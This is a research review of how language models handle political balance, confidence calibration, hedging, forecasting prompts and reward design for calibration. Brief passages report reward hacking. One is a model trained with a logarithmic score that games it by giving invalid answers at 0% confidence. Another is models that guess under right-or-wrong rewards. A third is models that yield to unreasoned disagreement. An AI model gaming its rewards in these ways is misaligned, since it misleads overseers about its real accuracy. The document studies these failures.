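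Developers also want balanced answers because people of all political views use their models. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says its Claude models should avoid volunteering political opinions, describe each side's views in terms that side would accept, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, while staying factually accurate on every topic. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit such traits, including answering in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative.

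Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats balance as a default that businesses building on Claude can turn off, for example to write one-sided material for debate practice. It also warns against "excessive caveats". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the company's principle "Seek the truth together" as a careful balance that includes not steering users with an agenda.

Anthropic tests for even-handedness with paired prompts. A model might argue for the Democrats' health policy in one conversation and the Republicans' in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports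 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 questions across 100 topics, worded from neutral to emotionally charged. GPT-5 grades each answer separately for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several views are legitimate, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI says bias is about 30% lower in the GPT-5 models.

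### Why even-handedness is not calibration

Neither test checks replies against known correct answers. Anthropic's compares two replies with each other, and OpenAI's compares one reply with a standard of fair treatment. A model that invented two studies for each side of a debate and described them with equal assurance could get full marks from Anthropic's grader for treating both sides fairly, despite being badly overconfident.

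The scoring could also penalise a well-calibrated model. Suppose ten good studies find that a policy works and one weak study finds that it doesn't. If one user asks what research supports the policy and another asks what research opposes it, accurate replies will differ in the strength of their evidence. A grader looking for similar evidence might mark them down. OpenAI's rules are less prone to this problem, because they penalise one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and allow factual disagreement with the user. But the grader still has to identify which questions have more than one legitimate answer.

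A model can be even-handed without weighing opposing views, because it can write two equally one-sided essays. Anthropic separately measures how often replies acknowledge the other side, partly by looking for "however" and "although" statements. Llama 4 did this in 31% of its replies, one of the four highest rates, even though it had the lowest score for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness but was not among the top four for acknowledging the other side. A measure that looks for "however" also shares a problem with AutoIC, since a model can learn to use the word without the reasoning that normally goes with it.

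Agreement between model graders is weak evidence that they judge even-handedness correctly, because models can share a bias toward neutral wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of replies even-handed when one was polite and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked.

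These tests are still useful for checking fairness, which is their purpose.

### Whether balance spreads to settled questions

False balance means presenting two sides as comparably strong when the evidence clearly favours one. Training for political balance could plausibly cause it. For example, it is well established that human activity is warming the climate, but an American reader may associate that claim with one party. If training rewards a model for sounding like neither party, a vague answer could earn a higher reward than an accurate one. Anthropic's written policy forbids this by requiring accuracy, but a reward model may not score answers as the policy requires.

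The published scores can't show how often this happens, because they don't grade answers for correctness. The available evidence is indirect and comes from ordinary factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was released after Anthropic had begun training for balance, yet with a plain prompt its wording had an ECE of 0.54 on SimpleQA. Because these questions are hard, the most likely explanation is that it stated many wrong answers too firmly, which is the opposite of false balance. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in the numerical tests described earlier, but nobody knows whether training for balance contributed. Trivia questions about dates and names may also be a poor test for false balance, since they don't resemble political questions.

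A direct test would train one of two copies of a model for balance, then ask both copies factual questions with well-established answers. Some questions would be politically charged and others not, with the two groups matched for difficulty. If the training caused false balance, the trained copy would word its correct answers more weakly or state lower confidence in them, especially on the charged questions. The test should also include charged questions on which the evidence is mixed, because lower confidence there may be an improvement.

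One way to reduce the risk is to separate facts from values within an answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on LessWrong, proposes that models explicitly identify empirical claims and value judgments instead of vaguely presenting both sides. On a carbon tax, for example, a model could say firmly that carbon dioxide warms the climate, give a range for the tax's likely effect on emissions, and explain why people disagree about who should pay. This method is untested, but it would let a model be fair without weakening claims it has good reason to make.

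### What readers do with hedges

Readers respond strongly to hedges, so it matters where models put them. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on obscure capitals, people usually relied on plain answers and looked up hedged ones. Tao and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, which found that people adjusted their reliance on a model to how confident it sounded, and that reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

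The table shows how much the placement of hedges matters for a hypothetical model that gets 70 of 100 questions right. Readers look up 90% of its hedged answers and 10% of its plain ones, roughly as in that experiment. In the last row, the model hedges on 40 answers, including 24 of its 30 mistakes.

| Where the model hedges | Answers looked up | Mistakes looked up, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 3 |
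| On every answer | 90 | 27 |
| On 40 answers at random | 42 | about 13 |
| On the 40 answers most likely to be wrong | 42 | about 22 |

Readers find a mistake in more than half of their look-ups when hedges are well placed, but in only 30% with any of the other patterns, the same as if they had picked answers at random. They catch the most mistakes when everything is hedged, but they have to check nearly every answer, and in practice they would probably soon stop.

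The best argument for hedging is that it can direct readers to the right answers, even if the model can only distinguish "I'm fairly sure" from "I'm guessing". Most readers never see a probability. Numbers would be more exact, and Ulmer and colleagues report that listeners tend to prefer them even though speakers prefer words. But people who struggle with numbers may misread a percentage, and "73%" can suggest a precision that the model doesn't have.

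Hedging can also protect trust over time. Ulmer and colleagues describe research on human speakers in which confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong, while hedged statements built trust that held up better after mistakes. A developer who compares answers one at a time won't see this effect, because raters judge each answer before its mistakes have affected them.

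Readers may also like well-written hedges more than reward models do. In Liu, Yona and colleagues' study, human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers in 83% of comparisons with answers produced by a simple instruction to express uncertainty. The judges picked the better answer but didn't have to decide whether to rely on it. To learn whether the hedges helped, researchers would have to let people act on the answers and count how many wrong ones they accepted and how many right ones they needlessly checked.

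## Prompting models to argue several sides before answering

A developer can prompt a model to consider several sides without retraining it. Because the model stays the same, any consistent change in its answers comes from the prompt. So far, such prompts have done little for accuracy, and some kinds of argument make models more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. Other methods also use alternative answers but rely more on calculation than on argument. A developer can have the model rate competing answers, or answer the same question many times, and then calculate a confidence level from the results.

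### Thirty-eight prompts for forecasting

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually broad test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 yes-or-no questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark, including whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The answers became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended.

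The control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 prompts each changed one thing, and the researchers classed nine of them in advance as dialectical, meaning they involved opposing views or competing answers. "Pros and cons" asked for reasons the event was likely or unlikely. "Premortem" asked the model to imagine that the event had happened and explain how, then to do the same imagining that it hadn't. "Propose-evaluate-select" asked for five candidate answers, an evaluation of each and a choice of the best.

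The table shows each prompt's effect on the Brier score in the main preregistered analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models. Negative numbers are improvements. The last column shows the average distance of forecasts from 50%.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
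| Hypothetical scenarios | −0.007 | 14.7 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | −0.004 | 16.2 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Simulated dialogue | +0.009 | 13.9 |
| Self-consistency | +0.009 | 16.3 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only propose-evaluate-select differed reliably from the control, and it made forecasts worse. The average effect of the nine prompts was close to zero (+0.002).

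All nine also reduced hedging by moving forecasts further from 50%. Even a prompt that warned against overconfidence left forecasts 13.7 points from 50%, slightly further than the control, and did not change the Brier score.

Bolder forecasts can be better ones if they lean the right way. If p is the forecast and y is the outcome, then

Brier score = 0.25 + average of (p − 0.5)² − 2 × average of (p − 0.5)(y − 0.5)

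The second term raises the Brier score as forecasts move away from 50%, and the third lowers it when they lean toward what actually happens. A rough estimate from the published averages suggests that if propose-evaluate-select had only moved the control's forecasts away from 50%, enough to match the spread of its own forecasts, the score would have risen by about 0.003. The actual rise was about ten times as large, so the prompt must also have pushed forecasts toward the wrong outcomes. It probably damaged discrimination as well as calibration.

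Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to propose and evaluate competing predictions in a single response. The final step may also have hurt performance, because a model that selects one of five candidates discards the other four, whereas an average would have kept some information from each.

A simpler preregistered analysis, which ignored the grouping of forecasts by question and model, was more favourable. Prompts for pros and cons, a premortem and hypothetical scenarios improved the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.014, but these gains were not significant after correction for the number of prompts. The gains from three other prompts remained significant. One asked for a general principle to guide the reasoning, and the other two asked how often similar events happen. Accurate human forecasters also tend to mention comparison classes.

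In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. One prompt asked for reasons for "no" and for "yes", a rating of each reason's strength, an initial probability and a check for over- or underconfidence. It resembles the 1980 experiment in which listing and rating reasons made people less overconfident, but it changed the Brier score by only +0.004. Another prompt, which combined pros and cons, a premortem, scenarios and questions about past frequency, changed the score by −0.009. Neither effect was significant, and no prompt reliably helped.

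The experiments could have missed a small benefit. The 95% interval for the effect of the pros-and-cons prompt runs from about −0.020 to +0.002, and an improvement of 0.01 would be useful given the control's score of about 0.22. The models also had no access to news, so, like people arguing with themselves, they had no new information to draw on.

### Newer models and the best human forecasters

AI forecasters have improved a lot since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best language-model bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.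 In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That comparison is less direct, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 38-prompt experiment on models this good. The nearest substitute is a Metaculus survey that compared bot makers' reported methods with their bots' scores in spring 2026. The correlation with score was −0.07 for having a model criticise its own forecast and −0.10 for scenario analysis. With only 41 bots, the first figure is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.37 to 0.24, so the survey rules out little except a strong effect. Bot makers also chose their own methods, so those who added self-critique may have differed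 in other ways.

Such correlations also change from season to season. In a review of its research, Metaculus (2026) reports that among prize-winning bots in fall 2025, the score had a correlation of 0.38 with explicitly calculating base rates and 0.48 with capping extreme predictions. Across the spring 2026 bots, the correlations were 0.02 and −0.03.

The review also describes small tests in which combining forecasts from several personas gave a bot little or no improvement. One prize winner called multiple personas a mistake and complained that the model making the final forecast was bad at being genuinely critical.

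In June 2025, Wilson found that automated prompt optimisation significantly improved GPT-4.1-nano's forecasts and moderately improved GPT-4.1's, but did not improve those of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The gain for GPT-4.1 did not hold in a live tournament that fall, where the model scored 2.76 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one.

Asking for a dialogue can make forecasts worse even when the model has recent news. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave models summaries of recent articles and had them write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. OpenAI's o3 did worse with the script (Brier score 0.199) than with a direct question (0.135). However, the prompt set the scene on the day the answer became known and described the two experts as never wrong. The fictional setting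 and the claim of infallibility may have hurt accuracy more than the dialogue format did.

### Debaters who both expect to win

Debate should make a model less confident when its opponent has good arguments. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* by running debates between ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech the models privately stated their chance of winning. The table shows the averages.

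| Opponent and information | After opening speech | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with the odds given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| A copy, with stated confidence made public | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Only one side can win, so the two debaters' true chances add up to 100%, and calibrated debaters would put their own chances at 50% on average in every cell. The models started out overconfident and became more so as they read their opponents' arguments. People also start out overconfident. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

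In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with estimates above 75% for their own chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both estimates could reasonably have been somewhat above 50% in a particular debate. But this difference in information can't explain the high averages, because calibrated estimates would still average 50% over many debates.

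The prompt called the stated chances "bets" and told the models to think of them as dollar amounts, an unusual way to ask for a probability. Still, when models were told their odds were 50%, their first bets averaged exactly 50%, so they seem to have treated the bets as probabilities.

These models had instructions to win, and their confidence was about whether they would win, not whether the motion was true. The results therefore apply most directly to a model that defends one view. A model that writes both sides of a debate has no side to defend, and in the forecasting experiment, a prompt asking for both sides barely changed accuracy or boldness.

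### Reasoning that raises confidence in wrong answers

Many prompts ask a model to reason step by step without mentioning opposing views. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested how such prompts affect a model's internal confidence, measured as the probability of the letter it chose. Seven models from 2024 answered the MMLU benchmark's questions twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning.

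Reasoning made the models more accurate, so some increase in confidence was justified. But confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Expected calibration error worsened for five of the seven models, including Llama 3.1 (8B), where it rose from 0.11 to 0.28. It improved for GPT-4o (0.13 to 0.11) and GPT-4o mini (0.21 to 0.18).

Fu and colleagues looked only at questions on which a model chose the same letter both times, to remove the effect of better answers. Accuracy on these questions is therefore the same both times, so a calibrated model's average confidence shouldn't change. Expected calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

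Because confidence rose more on wrong answers, the average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also narrowed. This suggests weaker discrimination, though the study doesn't report AUROC. Part of the problem is that the final letter's probability is a poor measure of confidence once a model has written out its reasoning. The kind of reasoning may matter too, since working through steps usually develops one line of thought, like the elaborative writing associated with higher confidence in people.

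### Clinging to an answer and giving in to criticism

Models can seem stubborn in one conversation and too easily persuaded in another. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, reproduced both behaviours in one experiment. Gemma 3 (12B) chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could vary its answer and accuracy. They also varied whether they showed Gemma its first answer.

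Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence even when the adviser's answer was blank. In that case, confidence ended up 21 points above the rational level, although Gemma had received no new information. This fits other evidence that models are too confident in their own answers.

The rational level comes from Bayes' rule. If an adviser with accuracy a disagrees with the first answer, then

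new odds = old odds × (1 − a)/a

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that Gemma is right fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, which is a confidence of 63%, so Gemma should keep its answer. But when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In this example, confidence would fall to about 37%, and Gemma would switch. Supporting advice moved its confidence 1.1 times as far as the rule prescribes.

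By the same rule, switching makes sense only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. Gemma switched much more readily than that when its first answer was hidden:

| Adviser's accuracy | Switching is rational below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-choice question is no better than a coin flip, so its disagreement should have no effect. Because the adviser also gave no reasons, Gemma was reacting to the disagreement alone. GPT-4o also showed both biases.

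When Gemma's prompt included both its own answer and opposing advice, its biases toward each partly cancelled, leaving its confidence 9 points too high on average. A developer could probably adjust the prompt until average confidence matched accuracy. That would improve calibration overall, but the model could still give too much weight to its own answer on some questions and to the advice on others.

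### Spreading confidence over rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO, has the model generate alternative answers and rate its confidence in each one separately, without arguing for them or comparing them side by side. A program then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total confidence across all the answers.

Suppose a model gives the capital of Australia and the birth year of an obscure painter, and is 95% confident in each answer.

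| | Capital | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | Canberra, 95% | 1874, 95% |
| Confidence in the first rival | Sydney, 10% | 1871, 85% |
| Confidence in the second rival | Melbourne, 5% | 1878, 70% |
| Total | 110% | 250% |
| Normalised confidence in the answer | 95/110 = 86% | 95/250 = 38% |

The normalised ratings help identify which answer to check, whereas the original ratings did not. Normalisation therefore improves discrimination when a model rates the alternatives to its wrong answers higher than the alternatives to its right ones. If the ratings totalled 200% on every question, normalisation would halve every confidence and leave the order unchanged.

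The calculation requires mutually exclusive answers. If the list for the capital also included "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" at 90%, the program would count the same answer twice. The total would rise to 200%, and confidence in "Canberra" would fall to 47.5% even though it is correct.

The list of candidate answers can also omit the correct one. If a model gives 60% to a wrong birth year and a total of 15% to two implausible alternatives, dividing each probability by the 75% total raises its confidence in the wrong year to 80%. Dividing only when the total exceeds 100% is safer, because the remaining probability may belong to an answer that isn't on the list.

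Even with a perfect list, dividing by the total makes the original confidence worse if it was already well calibrated, as in the example of the expert who imagined several futures for a country. Normalisation helps only if the extra confidence in the rivals reflects real uncertainty about the answer.

### Agreement across samples and debaters

A program can also estimate a model's confidence from how often repeated samples agree, but the samples have to be generated separately. The "self-consistency" prompt in the forecasting experiment asked for three answers within one response and then the most consistent one, and it didn't help. Answers written one after another in the same response aren't independent, and the later ones may just repeat the first.

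The same problem arises when several models debate and a program treats their final agreement as confidence. Suppose five models answer a two-choice question independently and each is right 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the majority is right:

| Vote before discussion | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% |

The size of the majority helps show which answers to trust, but if the minority always gives in during the debate, every vote ends 5 to 0. The majority is still right 68% of the time overall, but the final vote no longer shows which answers are more likely to be right. A program that treated unanimity as 88% or 100% confidence would be overconfident. Models that overreact to disagreement, as Gemma did, could easily produce this false consensus.

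Recording the votes before the discussion avoids that loss, but it doesn't make the models independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) argues that many debate experiments fail because they use similar models and encourage cooperation, and reports that debate among suitably diverse models can significantly improve accuracy. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the final level of agreement is a calibrated measure of confidence.

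Combining more forecasts doesn't always improve accuracy, because weak forecasters can make the average less accurate even when their errors differ. In the summer 2026 comparison, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while a team of the ten best trailed by 0.26.

### Arguments or arithmetic

Most of the evidence favours the arithmetic. None of the nine dialectical prompts reliably improved forecasts, and the largest estimated gain was 0.009. By comparison, Metaculus improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 with Platt scaling, which adjusts every forecast by a formula fitted to past results:

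new log-odds = A + B × old log-odds

The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different bots and questions. Like other recalibration methods, Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, but it doesn't require the model to generate arguments.

Normalisation and agreement can do more than arguments because they collect new information, either how the model rates rival answers or how often its own answer changes. Arithmetic then turns this information into a probability. Arguments could also supply new information, but a model that writes them usually also has to decide how much each one matters. The experiments on debate and criticism suggest that models do this badly, giving too much weight to their own arguments and to disagreement offered without reasons.

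Nobody seems to have tested the same arithmetic with and without written arguments. If a model rated the same rival answers with and without first arguing for each, any difference in AUROC would come from the arguments. The arguments could matter most earlier, when the model is listing possible answers. Working through the evidence about the painter may reveal that 1869 is also possible, and no formula can assign the right confidence to a year the model never considered.

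## Training models to reason over alternatives and state confidence

A prompt can make a model write about alternatives, but it doesn't give the model feedback on whether doing so helped, as reinforcement learning does. During reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions and becomes more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that earned high rewards, so the result depends on what the developer rewards. Scoring a model's confidence during training has usually improved calibration and often discrimination. Training models to take several perspectives has raised accuracy, but there is very little evidence on how it affects calibration.

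### Training that adds perspectives

Reasoning models develop a form of multi-perspective reasoning without being asked to. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each trace for perspective shifts, which explore another viewpoint, and reconciliation, which integrates conflicting viewpoints. After adjusting for length, they found that shifts were 21 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's, and reconciliation was 19 points more common. In QwQ-32B's traces, shifts were 38 points more common than in Qwen2.5-32B's, and reconciliation was 34 points more common.

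Kim and colleagues also tested whether this style of reasoning causes better answers. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they amplified an internal feature active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. The model then questioned itself and changed perspective more often, and its accuracy on the Countdown number puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Separately, they rewarded small base models only for correct answers and formatting, and the models began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models first trained on dialogue-like traces improved faster than those first trained on monologues, particularly early in training.

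These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration. Countdown would be a poor test of calibration because a model can check its own answer. If it has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and finds (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, it should be certain. Few factual questions can be checked this way. DeepSeek-R1 also changed perspective more often on harder problems, so the number of shifts might predict errors only because both increase with difficulty.

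Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models to take several perspectives deliberately. Their method, MultiRole-R1, has two stages:

1. The model invents roles with conflicting opinions about a question, reasons several times from each role, and keeps each role's most common answer. The researchers join the reasoning of three roles into one trace and fine-tune the model on 2,700 of these examples.
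2. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for varied text.

The training questions included ethical dilemmas and opinion surveys. For the survey questions, the researchers compared the answer given for each role, such as people of a certain nationality, with the recorded answer for that role. This replaces a question of value with a factual question about what a group believes, which a model could answer with a calibrated probability.

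Across four models, accuracy rose by an average of 14.1 points on the kinds of question used in training and by 5.8 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Very little of this came from rewarding variety, since the full method averaged only about 1 point higher across the four models and six main benchmarks than the same training with a reward for correctness alone. The variety reward also measures wording, such as vocabulary and sentence length, which a model can vary without considering another view.

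The role-based fine-tuning helped more, but the main comparisons don't include a model fine-tuned on the same amount of single-role reasoning, so some of the gain may come from training on filtered examples rather than from the roles. Wang, Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity but not confidence.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for graders that give only 1 or 0 and never give 1 for an abstention. Many public tests create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks,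 including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is the same whether the model states 51% or 100% confidence, so it doesn't teach the model when to say 60%. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with such a reward on mathematics problems. On new problems, the model's accuracy was 78.9% and its ECE was 0.211, equal to its error rate, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 before training to 0.502, which is no better than chance.

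A developer could give partial credit for "I don't know". With a credit of 0.3, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 30%. Its choice to answer or abstain shows only whether it puts that chance above or below 30%, and it is hard to choose the right amount of credit. *UCPO*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that existing rewards for expressing uncertainty can lead to overconfidence and to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways the developer did not intend. Its method adjusts the reward for uncertainty as the model changes and based on the difficulty of each question.

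### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term subtracted is the Brier score of that one answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

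p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model should also give the answer it rates most likely to be right. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. With a right-or-wrong reward, its expected reward would be 0.70 whatever confidence it stated.

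Averaging the reward over many questions and applying Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score gives

average reward = f² + resolution − reliability

where f is the share of right answers. Of the four hypothetical models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, the overconfident model A and the underconfident model B would earn 0.45. Model C, which always says 70%, would earn 0.49, and model D, whose confidence helps identify its mistakes, would earn 0.55. RLCR therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration, which a fixed bonus for hedging does not. If weighing rival answers helps a model recognise its mistakes, RLCR should reinforce the habit even if nobody asks for it.

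Some proper scoring rules fail in this formula. One is the logarithmic score, which penalises a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q). Under this rule, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever p is below about 65%, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem on a toy task. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so its ECE was perfect but its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty has an upper limit. With the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative.

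Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. Later comparisons found that it lowered accuracy in some cases. Finlay and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model after training it on mathematics. It answered 42.8% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions correctly with RLCR and 59.9% with a right-or-wrong reward. RLCR did not lower the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.6% on GPQA with RLCR and 47.6% with a right-or-wrong reward.

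RLCR may include a little multi-perspective reasoning. A version of its prompt published in 2026 has the model answer and then analyse where it could be wrong, including other approaches that might lead to different answers. Part of RLCR's benefit could therefore come from this analysis. Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers to judge whether a model's answers were right. They report on their project page that larger classifiers could infer confidence from the solution alone, while smaller ones benefited from written reasoning about uncertainty. Writing out doubts may therefore matter less for more capable models.

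### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues' own method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over multiple attempts at that problem. After answering, the model estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this estimate with whether the answer is correct. The table shows results on new mathematics problems for several kinds of training. The CALIBER results use the confidence stated after answering.

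| Training | ECE, 7B model | AUROC, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | AUROC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond learning the format | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Confidence after answering, scored against the success rate on the problem | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
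| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Every method that scored the confidence stated after the answer improved both calibration and discrimination. Scoring only the confidence stated before reasoning gave the 30B model an excellent ECE but an AUROC close to chance. Like model C, it stated roughly its average success rate for every problem.

The method in the fifth row gives the model the same target for every attempt at a problem, whether or not the attempt succeeds, yet its AUROC is almost as high as CALIBER's. Much of the discrimination in these results therefore probably comes from recognising hard problems rather than wrong answers.

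CALIBER's statements of confidence before and after reasoning give some idea of what the reasoning adds. On questions outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points after reasoning when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction but small. Some of the change may also reflect signs that emerge during reasoning that a question is hard.

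The same training can affect two models differently. On GPQA, CALIBER reduced the 7B model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 by lowering its confidence in general, while its AUROC barely changed (0.584 to 0.585). The 30B model's ECE fell from 0.248 to 0.025 and its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731, so its confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Better calibration with fewer hedges

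Wang, Zuo and colleagues argue that matching confidence to an exact target interferes with learning to reason. When they varied the weight on the Brier penalty, better calibration tended to cost accuracy. Their alternative, reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), rewards differences in confidence within a single reasoning trace:

1. The researchers cut the trace at several points and make the model answer immediately, four times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning is so far.
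2. A probe on the model's hidden states learns to predict this share, and its prediction serves as the model's confidence.
3. The model earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus a smaller one for the margin. The margin is average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers were right, minus average confidence at the other points.

The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column compares two ways of combining repeated answers to the same question. A majority vote counts each answer once, while a weighted vote adds up the confidence in each answer.

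| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Change in accuracy from weighting votes by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.3% | 0.101 | – |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 62.1% | 0.130 | +0.4 points |
| RLCR | 61.0% | 0.189 | −0.8 points |
| RLCM | 61.8% | 0.091 | +1.5 points |

The ECE figures are not fully comparable because RLCR's come from confidence the model states and the others come from a probe. The voting results are more informative. Weighting votes by confidence helps only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the gain. The improvement of 1.5 points is small, but it is evidence that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which multi-perspective reasoning should help it do.

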